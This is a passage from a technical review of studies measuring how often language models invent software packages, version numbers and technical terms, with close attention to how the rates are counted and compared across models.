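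The models fell for a misspelling of a real package in 14% of cases, against 94% for well-formed but nonexistent npm packages. Correcting a misspelling takes a different ability from recognising an invented name, so the lower rate doesn't show that models are good at spotting one kind of false name. To correct a misspelling, the model needs to know the popular package that the user meant, and if it writes the familiar name out of habit, the grader counts the answer as correct. A well-formed invention doesn't closely resemble a real package in this way, so the model would have to recognise that no package has that name.

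### Size, reasoning and specialist training

The hallucination rates from Dasu and colleagues show that larger models are much better at rejecting impossible algorithms but only somewhat better at rejecting nonexistent software.

| Model size | Theoretically impossible requests | Plausible nonexistent software | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
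| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason is that textbooks and web pages repeatedly state well-known impossibility results, so a model can learn them like any other fact, but hardly any text states that a particular package was never published. To reject an invented package name, a model must know the real packages well enough to infer that it is not among them.

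The table does not isolate the effect of size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so newer training methods could account for some of the improvement. The researchers also ran the twelve smaller models in a compressed form that stores each parameter with less precision. For nonexistent software, the correlation between size and hallucination (−0.47) could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

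The larger model hallucinated less overall in one model family but not in another. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters share a training recipe, and both hallucinated on 46% of all the impossible requests. The larger one did slightly better on impossible theory (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent software (80% against 79%). Qwen2.5-Coder's overall rate was 69% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

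Jung and Gonen found that the largest model in a family can hallucinate the most. When they asked five Qwen 3 models where invented events took place, the hallucination rate fell from 33% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 16% for the 14-billion one, then rose to 43% for the 32-billion one. For Llama 3, it rose from 4% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion. The Llama result agrees with an earlier one from Bang and colleagues, in which the 8-billion model had a low rate but also declined most questions. Larger models may therefore seem worse at recognizing invented things partly because they are more willing to answer.

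Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, showed the widest gap between recognising an invention and acting on that recognition. When Jung and Gonen asked whether invented technical terms existed, GPT-OSS 20B at its low reasoning setting accepted only 4% of them. It accepted 55% when asked for a meaning and 73% when asked for a place. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B accepted 9% when asked about existence and 67% when asked for a meaning. These models differ from the non-reasoning ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the wider gap.

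More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS. At the medium setting, its rate on the place questions fell from 73% to 44%. However, Jung and Gonen scored only completed answers, and at that setting the model finished 25% of those questions before reaching its length limit, so the scored answers may not be typical.

A rerun by Dasu and colleagues suggests that some unfinished answers would have been refusals. MiniMax-M2.7 ran out of space on ten prompts, nine of which had been scored as failures. When the team sampled these again, six of the nine became refusals. MiniMax-M3 ran out of space on 28 of its 361 prompts, including eight that were solvable. With eight times the space, it finished 23 of the 28. Counting blank answers as hallucinations raised its rate from 23% to about 28%. The lower figure is more informative about whether models recognise false names, because a blank answer doesn't mislead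 the user with an invented package.

MiniMax-M3 was also the only model that did much better than the others on nonexistent software. It hallucinated on 31% of those requests, and on 50% of the npm and Rust ones. Long reasoning may have helped, but reasoning alone is not enough to prevent hallucination, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68% of all the impossible requests, compared with 37% for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-Coder of the same size.

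Specialist training doesn't reliably stop models from accepting invented terms either. Jung and Gonen asked medical and legal models about invented terms from their own fields and averaged the acceptance rates over the four kinds of question. Google's MedGemma 4B accepted 47% of the medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral accepted 76%, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model it was based on. SaulLM, a legal model, accepted 90% of the legal terms, compared with 64% for the same Mistral model. Learning a field's vocabulary might make invented terms look more familiar without teaching the model which terms are real, but these three comparisons can't establish the cause.

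### Errors that the headline rates leave out

A response can abstain on the planted name and still contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 responses (17% of all 64) contained something false or nonexistent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 28%.

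One prompt asked where an invented "Delta Air train crash" took place. Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that no well-known event of that name seemed to exist. But the invented name also led the model to fabricate an alternative, in which Delta grounded a plane in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. A user might well trust this alternative more because the model had just been careful about the original.

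Dasu and colleagues found that 77% of the hallucinations about nonexistent software would cause an error when the developer tried to install, import or call something that wasn't there. Another 18% used only real code and attached the fictional name to it, for example in a comment or in the explanation. Such a program could run without errors and pass a registry check, but the user would still believe that the fictional tool exists.

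False claims of this kind were much more common for impossible algorithms, where they made up 80% of the hallucinations. One request relied on a guarantee about computer memory that Intel's processors do not provide. The larger gpt-oss model produced a quotation, supposedly from Intel's manual, that stated the guarantee, and then wrote a program that depended on it.

### Whether invented names stand in for rare ones

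Most people have no reason to ask about *entermolecule chemistry*, but they do ask about obscure diseases and little-known events. To test whether behaviour on invented names predicts behaviour on such topics, Jung and Gonen asked models the same questions about real concepts, both rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common (at least 500). Abstention on invented names correlated much more strongly with abstention on rare concepts than with abstention on common ones.

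The correlation of 0.755 with rare concepts accounts for only about 57% of the variation, and it doesn't mean the two rates are equal. Some of the contrast with common concepts may be statistical, because many of the models rarely abstained on them, and a rate that hardly varies tends to correlate weakly with other rates.

How models abstained provides some separate support. Most models used a similar mix of responses for invented and rare names, including admitting uncertainty, asking for context and suggesting that the user had meant something else. With common concepts, models more often treated the concept as real and rejected only the question, for instance by replying that the concept has no particular place of origin.

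This similarity makes models easier to test, because invented names are easy to make up, but it also makes them harder to improve. If a model cannot tell an obscure real thing from an invented one, training it to express doubt about unfamiliar names will make it express doubt about real ones too. Researchers have studied model internals to look for a signal that might distinguish the two.

How much such mistakes matter depends on how often users supply false names. People usually ask about software they have seen somewhere, so most of the names they give are probably real. Suppose that 1 name in 100 is false, and that a model doubts 80% of false names and 5% of real ones. Out of 10,000 names, it would rightly doubt 80 and wrongly doubt 495, so about six in seven of its doubts would be mistaken. On a benchmark made up mostly of invented names, most of its doubts would be correct, so this problem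 would not show up.

In the experiments by Dasu and colleagues, current coding models almost never refused the solvable versions of the requests, so there seems to be plenty of room for more caution. But a request that names a popular library is easy to accept. A stricter control would use real packages with very few users, which might be as unfamiliar to a model as the invented ones.

Results on the solvable requests also suggest that models have a general tendency to invent things, not just when given trick questions. Models hallucinated on 5% of these requests, in one case by calling functions missing from Java's standard library. Models that hallucinated more often on the solvable requests also tended to hallucinate more on the impossible ones, with a correlation of 0.64.

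### Closed models and system cards

None of the three experiments tested a closed model released in 2026. The newest closed models tested were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they did not stand out. In the test with 1,060 invented terms, Jung and Gonen found that Flash gave a meaning for 33% and Pro for 35%, compared with 9% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. When asked whether invented events, works and places existed, Pro accepted 29% as real and Flash 22%. Flash also judged all the answers in the study, including its own. Labels from four people on 120 responses supported its general reliability as a judge.

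Some evidence about newer models comes from system cards, in which developers report their own tests of a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes a test of false premises, separate from its tests of factual hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, reports that the model did better than any other Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. But a false premise can be any mistaken assumption in a question, so a model that does well on such a test may still accept made-up names.

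Later results show uneven progress on abstention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

*Behold Mythos!* describes a similar split in AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 came first for factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. Both tests use questions about real facts, so a model can improve its score by learning more of them. When a question uses an invented name, a model can improve only by recognising that the name is unfamiliar and saying so, because there are no facts to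 learn.

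## Counting the package names that models invent

Programmers who use a coding assistant usually describe a task and let the model choose the packages, so the name of a nonexistent package in the answer usually comes from the model rather than the prompt. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these names, because a script can check each one against a registry. But the names are hard to count correctly, and some that researchers first reported as invented came from correct code.

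### From a question to a count

The best-known counts use prompts from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). About half of the prompts are popular questions from 240 topic tags on the programming forum Stack Overflow. A Llama 2 model generated the rest as coding tasks from the descriptions of thousands of popular packages, one task per description.

After the models have written their code, the researchers extract the package names. An install command, such as `pip install` followed by a name, identifies the package unambiguously, but only about 7% of the outputs in this experiment contained one. Import statements are far more common, but they name modules, the units of code inside a package, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives two familiar Python examples. Programmers install opencv-python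 but import `cv2`, and install Pillow but import `PIL`. Anyone who looks up only the imported name may mistake a real package for an invented one.

Spracklen and colleagues got around this by showing each program to the model that had written it and asking which packages the program needed. Separately, they asked which packages would help with the original question. Churilov, who reused the prompts in 2026, read names from install commands and import statements, then removed the import names of known packages.

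The last step is to look up each name. Spracklen and colleagues used lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024. Churilov queried each live registry using two methods, repeated the checks at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as absent only if every check agreed.

Researchers can report the rate of invented names per mention (the invented share of all package mentions) or per answer (the share of answers with at least one invented name). Suppose a model answers 200 questions and mentions 300 packages. Twelve mentions, spread over eight answers, are invented, so both rates are 4%. If the model had declined a random half of the questions, it would have made about six invented mentions out of 150, which is still 4%. But only about four of the 200 responses would contain one, so the rate per answer would be 2%.

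### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and 13 open ones, including CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. All 16 wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 of those cases (19.7%) the package did not exist. There were 205,474 distinct names among these invented packages.

The average rate per mention was 5.2% for the OpenAI models and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.6% in Python and 4.0% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26.1% and 35.7%.

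Part of the gap between the two groups may come from the way the researchers collected the names. When they asked which packages would help with a question, they told the model to begin its reply with the name of a package, so a model that followed this instruction had to name one even for the questions that needed none. The install commands that the models wrote without being asked allow a rough check, though programs that contain them may differ from the rest in other ways. In Python, the three OpenAI models invented names in install commands about as often as they did overall. Twelve of the 13 open models did so less often in install commands, where CodeLlama 7B's rate was 16%, compared with 26% overall. The open models still had much higher rates than OpenAI's in most of these comparisons.

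### The same questions in 2026

Churilov ran the prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The table gives the November 2026 version of the results and shows how often each model declined or returned no usable code. The last column is calculated from the two before it and excludes those responses.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Declined or no usable code | Usable answers with an invented name |
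|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

Leaving out the unusable responses moves GPT-5.4-mini from the lowest rate per answer to the third highest. It stays below Gemini 2.5 Pro because its usable answers mention fewer packages, about 0.7 each compared with 0.9. The 31.5% includes both empty replies and the reply "none", so it doesn't measure caution about package names. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the figures may not reflect how it usually behaves.

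The rate per mention is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular package in an answer. A company that wants to know how many of its requests will produce an invented name needs the rate per answer, with refusals counted as answers.

All five rates per mention fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for OpenAI's models in the 2024 study. Churilov's conclusion that the newest models are about as good as the best commercial ones were then is roughly right, but the 3.59% is for Python alone. All five newer models had higher rates than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (4.4% to 6.0%, against 3.59%) and lower rates in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%, against 4.0%). The two studies also extracted names differently. Spracklen and colleagues released their prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which could make the 2026 rates too low.

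In the earlier study, the average rate was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%). Churilov found the opposite for every model. The difference is even larger per answer, with Python's rate five to nine times JavaScript's, partly because JavaScript answers mention fewer packages. Churilov suggests that models invent Python names more often because real ones follow a mixture of conventions, which gives a model more ways to assemble a plausible but wrong name.

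The way researchers extract names may matter too. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, tested 11 models from around 2024 and also found fewer inventions in JavaScript (14.7% of answers) than in Python (23.1%). Like Churilov, they took names from import statements, so the method may explain the reversal as much as the newer models do. Import names that differ from package names are a particular problem in Python. Churilov's list of known cases has only about 1,157 entries, so some correct Python imports probably still count as inventions.

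Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has closed, but the evidence is from one open model, DeepSeek V3.2. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages in four languages. Between 16% and 48% of the packages the models named did not exist. Several of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer small models may do better.

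Those figures pool all the packages that a model named, so prompts that produced long lists carry more weight. Djire and colleagues also calculated a rate for each prompt and averaged them, counting prompts that produced no packages as zero. For the smallest Qwen model's answers about Rust, the pooled rate was 63% and the per-prompt average was 40%. The average is more informative for a programmer who asks that model one question.

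### How correct code inflated the count

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models had invented. Those versions treated import names as package names and checked names against package lists from 2025, although the models wrote their answers in April 2026. The live checks removed 1,592 of the 7,955 supposedly invented mentions, or one fifth.

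| Reason for removing the mention | Mentions removed, all five models |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 906 |
| Name that breaks the registry's naming rules | 305 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 299 |
| Existence uncertain | 75 |
| Other | 7 |

Import names account for 57% of the correction and outdated lists for about 19%. Names that break the naming rules, such as those containing a space, do not exist either. But nobody could register them, so counting them does not help measure the risk of an attack.

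The list of shared names changed for similar reasons. Churilov could not reproduce the figure of 127 because the stored data contained 139 names. Of these, 26 came only from correct import statements, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error and three were uncertain. That left 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Import names were especially likely to be on this list because any competent model that uses a popular package will write the same correct import.

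The JavaScript part of the list may still be too long. Four of its 16 names belong to Ember, a framework for building websites, and they account for 148 of the 209 mentions. One of them, `@ember/service`, is a module inside Ember's main package, so no separate npm package has that name, but Ember programs import it by that name. Churilov's correction for import names covered only Python, so at least some of these mentions may be correct code.

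Djire and colleagues identify another source of error, which is counting Python's standard-library modules as invented packages. Modules such as `os` and `math` come with the language and have no entry on PyPI. Counting them as invented would have raised the average Python rate in their main test from 24.7% to 32.3%. They argue that earlier studies made this mistake, but Churilov looked for standard-library modules among the names flagged in the earlier versions and found none, so the problem does not affect every study.

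Small changes in how a tool extracts package names can greatly change a model's apparent failure rate. Raj and Sahu built a tool that warns programmers about suspicious packages. Its first version flagged at least one name on 79% of prompts even after retries, partly because it mistook words such as "github" in ordinary English sentences for package names. With the same model, reading names only from code lowered this to 57%, and adding a table of 24 import names, along with a software update, lowered it to 30%. These percentages are rough because each version ran on only about 60 to 70 prompts, and the sets only partly overlapped.

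### A high count in Rust

Packages in Rust, a programming language for fast, low-level software, are called crates, and their registry is crates.io. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models 2,794 Rust tasks and extracted 48,494 crate names from the answers. They counted 10,779 of these (22.2%) as invented. Claude 4 Opus had the highest rate, at 26.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 16.2%, which is more than three times its overall rate in Churilov's study.

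Differences between models and settings that mattered in Python and JavaScript hardly mattered in Rust. Open models had a slightly lower rate of invented package names than commercial ones (20.8% against 23.3%). Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was about 20% at both half a billion and 32 billion parameters. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, had no consistent effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models have seen too little Rust for greater size to help.

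Another possible explanation is that some of the flagged code was correct. About 45% of the flagged names were modules in Rust's standard library, including `thread`, the name flagged most often. A program that contains the line `use std::thread` can correctly write `thread::spawn` further down. The researchers think the model confused these modules with external crates, but their extraction rule treats the first part of such an expression as a crate, and they describe no check for an earlier `use` line. Five of the ten most frequent names are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which a misread tab character could produce. Detection errors like these would affect all models about equally, which would help explain why size and temperature made so little difference.

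If all the standard-library modules counted as real, the rate would fall to about 12%, so 22% is probably too high. But 12% is still well above Churilov's figures for Python, so Rust may well be harder for models. These names also pose less immediate danger than names in a Python install command, because Rust downloads a crate only if the programmer lists it in a separate project file.

### How the questions affect the rate

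In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) ran six models on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python exercises that make heavy use of libraries. Once they had allowed for import names, hardly any of the 1,134 programs imported a nonexistent package. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had included an invented name in 5.1% of its Python answers in Churilov's test. At that rate, about ten of its 189 programs here would have contained one.

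This is probably because the exercises specify which well-known library to use. Churilov's prompts more often leave the choice to the model, which then has to recall a name. An assistant would probably invent few names when helping maintain a project with a fixed set of packages, and more when asked to find a tool for an unfamiliar job.

Krishna and colleagues used prompts at the other extreme. Each model answered 91 prompts five times in each of three languages. Several tasks involved obscure systems, including a desktop computer from the 1970s, and one of the seven wordings asked for five libraries at once. They measured the share of answers with at least one invented package, which rises with the number of packages requested. That share ranged from 0.22% (one of 455 answers) to 46.2%. They also counted a package as invented if someone registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, even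 if it existed by the time of the test. This makes sense for judging what a model could have learned, but Churilov would count such a package as real.

Larger models generally invented package names less often in this study, as did models with higher scores on HumanEval, a test of programming ability. The correlation between HumanEval score and the rate of invented names was −0.79, though across only ten models. The rate nearly doubled when the researchers asked for code that used nonexistent packages. This fits the results for planted names, though the researchers caution that they tried few such prompts.

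Even within Churilov's study, the rate depended on the type of prompt. Across all five models, it was 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions for Stack Overflow questions and 4.8% to 5.4% for tasks based on package descriptions. Churilov suggests that the description-based tasks are further from what the models saw in training. But in the 2024 study, 15 of the 16 models had a higher Python rate on the Stack Overflow questions. Many of those questions may not have needed a package, and the instruction to name one anyway could have led to the most invented names in those cases.

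Both studies found more invented package names for questions and packages that were popular in 2023 than for older ones. For the 2026 models, a more likely reason than the knowledge cutoff is that the newer packages appear in less text overall. The cutoff was a natural explanation in 2024, but the 2026 models must have been trained on a good deal of text written in and after 2023.

### Why the same names come back

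Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented names are accidents, produced when the model happens to pick an unlikely token. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

Chance alone would not produce this pattern. If every name had a 50% chance of returning on each run, only about one in 1,000 would return all ten times, and equally few would never return. The results look more like a mixture of invented names that models repeat reliably and others that they rarely repeat. The main experiment used a temperature near zero when asking for package lists. If the reruns did too, a model would have tended to repeat its answers anyway. But a name that a model repeats at that setting is its most probable answer, so unlucky sampling cannot explain it.

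Another of their experiments supports this. When they stopped the models from generating low-probability tokens, which should have prevented many accidental inventions, the rate of invented names rose slightly. Randomness can still add errors, and GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8% at its highest temperature. But reducing randomness does not remove the invented names to which a model assigns the highest probability.

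Stable names can still be unique to one model. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov's 104 shared names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the newer study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. On average, each shared name appeared 26 times and each of the others fewer than twice.

All five models answered the same questions, which makes some overlap more likely, but five models that made up names at random would almost never agree on one. Churilov proposes two explanations for the overlap. The first is shared training text. If many tutorials refer to a package by an informal name or by its module's name, models from different companies could all learn the wrong name from them. The second is that models extend naming patterns too far.

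One of Churilov's examples shows how the second explanation might work. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program using OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring software. It loaded a package called `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and on the next line it loaded the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. The project has published 170 packages under the same prefix, so a new combination of familiar parts can easily look right. (Only the prefix's owner can publish under it, so an outsider could not register the invented name.)

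Some other evidence also suggests that invented names follow patterns. Of the invented Python names in the 2024 study, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so the models had apparently remembered a name but attached it to the wrong language. In the Rust study, 39% of the frequent invented names, excluding standard-library modules, came from other languages or platforms. Memories of deleted packages explain very little, since Spracklen and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the invented Python names belonged to packages that were listed on PyPI before 2023 and later removed.

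The evidence is less clear on whether invented names are mostly slight misspellings of real ones. In the 2024 study, only 13% of the distinct Python names were within two character changes of a real package, and almost half were at least six changes away. In the Rust study, 41% of invented mentions were within two changes, but that study counted every appearance of a name, so frequent names had more influence, and the suspected extraction errors may have added to the total. Of Churilov's 104 shared names, 54 are one change away from a registered package. With 857,000 names on PyPI and about 4.2 million on npm, many plausible names will be close to a real one by coincidence. Churilov dropped an earlier test that allowed two changes because 81 of the 104 names passed it.

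Shared training text cannot fully explain why different models invent the same names. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company and presumably learned from much of the same material. Yet only 18% of the names that either one invented were common to both, compared with 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Churilov cannot tell whether those last two models share training data or developed the same naming patterns separately.

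None of these studies searched training text for the invented names, though researchers could do so for models whose training data is public, such as OLMo. If a shared name were common in old tutorials, the model would be repeating someone else's mistake, and cleaning the training data might help. If the name appeared nowhere, the model must have assembled it from familiar parts, and cleaning the data would make no difference.

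## Version numbers that were never released

When a model gives a false version number, it usually has the package right. Libraries such as numpy and requests appear in so much Python code that a coding model is bound to know their names, but it may not know which releases they have had. False versions therefore test more detailed knowledge than invented packages do. They are also less dangerous. Only a project's maintainers can publish a new version, so an outsider can't register the missing one, and the usual result is a failed installation.

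### Counting false versions in Python code

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. Their benchmark, PinTrace, covers 267 libraries. Each model answered every question in two formats. In the inline format, the model had to write a version number in a comment beside each library it imported, and in the other it had to add a requirements file, which lists the packages that Python's installer should fetch. The researchers then looked up each version on PyPI.

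The inline answers contained 26,691 library uses, and 2,998 of them (11.23%) matched no valid release. In 2,757 of these, the version followed the library's numbering convention but was not a valid release. In the other 241, the researchers could not find the package name on PyPI, either because the model had given the import name or because their table of import names had gaps. Their check also rejected releases that maintainers had withdrawn, so some of the 2,757 may once have been available.

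The 11.23% is a share of all library uses, including those where the model gave no version, so it understates how often a stated version is wrong. The paper's validity column covers only stated versions. Its percentages imply about 20,000 stated versions in the inline answers, of which about 2,780, or 14%, were invalid. The other 200 or so of the 2,998 were probably libraries with no stated version whose names the researchers could not find.

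A model's ranking can reverse depending on whether the rate of invalid versions is per library use or per declared version. Of the ten models, Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate per library use (7.3%) and the highest per declared version (20.6%), because it gave a version for only 27% of the libraries it used. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of the libraries it used, and 8.7% of those versions were invalid.

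In requirements files, where a bare package name is acceptable, the models gave versions for less than a third of the libraries, and a larger share of those versions were real. GPT-5.4's figures work out to two invalid versions out of 176, compared with about 198 out of 2,272 in the inline format. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to treating a library without a version as the latest release, but that can't explain the percentages, which match counts of declared versions alone. The models may have abstained by leaving out the versions they were least sure of.

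### A missing suffix and a correct guess

OpenCV, an image-processing library, gives its Python releases four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each gave the version as 4.8.0 in 16 places, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14. An instruction to install exactly 4.8.0 fails because no release has that number. The models seem to have applied the usual three-part pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect a common source in the training text, since models from different companies make the same mistake. The models had the right series of releases and dropped only the last part of the number, but the error counts the same as a version with no basis at all.

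Six models named version 2.2.5 of numpy, a library for numerical work. That version came out in April 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, which the study lists as falling between April 2024 and January 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot have learned this version from training data and must have extended the sequence of earlier releases.

That conclusion is too strong for five of the six models. For four of them, the researchers got the cutoff by asking the model itself. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found that cutoffs reported by models or declared by developers can be months or even years away from the measured ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that only a model's release date sets a firm limit on what it could have learned. The five models came out between July 2025 and February 2026, so they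 may have seen numpy 2.2.5 in training. The exception is Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released on 5 April 2025, the same month as the numpy version. That left almost no time for the version to enter the training data, so the model's answer was almost certainly a guess.

The study can't show how often such guesses succeed. If a model guesses a later version that is never released, the guess has no release date and the study counts it as invalid. Only correct guesses are counted as real releases from after the cutoff. Kimi-K2.5 named the most of these releases (95, or 3.75% of its versions), though its cutoff was obtained by asking the model.

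If a test only checks whether a version exists, a model can pass it by guessing. Suppose the last release a model saw of some library was 2.2.2, and the project has since published 2.2.3 to 2.2.6. If the model picks a number from 2.2.3 to 2.2.7 at random, it will name a real release four times out of five without knowing about any of them. The share of the versions a model names that exist is therefore an upper limit on the share it knows. The two are likely to differ most for projects that release often and number their releases regularly. A tester could separate knowledge from guessing by asking for something the model can't infer from the numbering, such as what the release changed.

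### Old versions, and versions supplied in the prompt

Models seldom guess versions from after their cutoffs because they mostly name old releases. In the inline answers, the median release date of a model's versions was 9 to 31 months before its cutoff. Kimi-K2.5 had the shortest lag and Qwen3.5-397B the longest, but their median versions date from July and June 2023. The lags differ almost entirely because the listed cutoffs are April 2024 and January 2026, and both dates came from the models themselves. The exact lags are therefore unreliable, but the models clearly tend to name old versions.

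Wang and colleagues think this happens because older releases have had more time to accumulate mentions in documentation and dependency files. The answers do cluster on a few popular releases. Version 2.31.0 made up 75% of the answers for requests, and 1.24.3 made up 43% of those for numpy. The questions may also have contributed, since three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022 and some may have called for older code.

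The researchers then tried changing the prompt. One version told the models to avoid releases with known security flaws. In another, the researchers named a specific release to use for each library, chosen from public vulnerability and release records. The table shows the average results for the ten models. The security figures come from PinTrace, and the rest, from BigCodeBench, show how many programs installed and passed an automatic check of whether the code fits the installed releases.

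| Prompt | Tasks with a known security flaw | Programs that installed and passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inline prompt | 50% | 32% |
| Instruction to avoid flawed releases | 50% | 41% |
| Release supplied for each library | 19% | 88% |

The instruction made no difference to security on average, even though 72% to 91% of the flaws were public before each model's cutoff. But it helped some models write programs that installed, most of all Kimi-K2.5, whose share of installable programs rose from 33% to 60%. Supplying the releases helped far more. Adding descriptions of each library's functions made little further difference.

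This experiment did not count nonexistent versions, so it isn't a direct test of invention. A nonexistent version makes installation fail, and every release in the registry's records is real. But installation also fails when two real versions conflict or when an old release no longer works with a current version of Python, so removing nonexistent versions can explain only part of the rise from 32% to 88%. The models also used some libraries that were not on the supplied list and had to choose versions for those themselves.

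### Where the figure of 27.76% comes from

Wang and colleagues also cite a much higher hallucination rate, 27.76%, which comes from Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* and covers only GPT-5. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software dependencies, took packages from real business applications and asked GPT-5 which version of each to upgrade to. Of the 36,870 versions GPT-5 recommended, 10,235 did not exist in npm, PyPI, Maven Central (for Java) or NuGet (for .NET).

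The denominator is the number of recommendations, so the closest figure in PinTrace is the 14% of declared versions. Upgrading is probably the harder task, because a good answer is often a recent release that the training data contains little about, whereas the models in PinTrace could name a popular old one.

GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each recommendation. It invented 1.69% of the versions it rated as high confidence, 19.20% of those rated medium and 47.38% of those rated low. Only 23 of the 10,235 invented versions had a high rating, although Sonatype warns that AI makes dangerous mistakes with high confidence. A developer could therefore have used the ratings to avoid most of the invented versions. But GPT-5 gave a high rating to fewer than 4% of its recommendations, so a developer who accepted only those would have had to look up the rest.

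A follow-up, Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, compared seven models on about 37,000 packages. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented about one in four of the versions they recommended, and the best of the newer models invented about one in 16. Over the same period, recommendations to stay on the current version rose from about 17% to about 33% of the total. Sonatype concludes that the newer models became more cautious without learning which versions exist.

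Its own figures suggest that caution is only part of the explanation. Advice to keep the current version rose by about 16 percentage points, while invented versions fell by about 19, so some of the improvement would remain even if every extra recommendation to keep the current version had replaced an invented one. Among recommendations to change versions, the share naming an invented version fell from roughly 30% to 9%. The newer models' training data may have included more of the relevant releases, since the packages came from applications that Sonatype had scanned in mid-2025. Keeping the current version can also be the right advice. Some packages had no newer release, and 93% to 95% of the recommendations to keep the current version concerned versions without known flaws.

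Sonatype also gave GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model, a tool that looks up recommended releases. On 397 difficult packages, the model's rate of invented versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%, below the 32.0% of Claude Opus 4.6 without the tool. The starting rate is artificially high because Sonatype chose about 220 of the packages because GPT-5 Nano had already gotten them wrong. That choice affects the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 less. Sonatype sells the tool, so it has an interest in the result.

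### Denying releases that exist

A model that rejects every unfamiliar name will also reject real things that appeared after its training cutoff. Researchers have measured this error for scholarly papers. For products, software releases and AI models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 seems to consist of case reports, so nobody can yet say how often it happens in those cases.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked twelve language models to pick out fabricated references without looking anything up. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have later training cutoffs, wrongly flagged 12.0% and 7.3% of them. They may be better at handling unfamiliar papers, or they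 may have seen these ones in training, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

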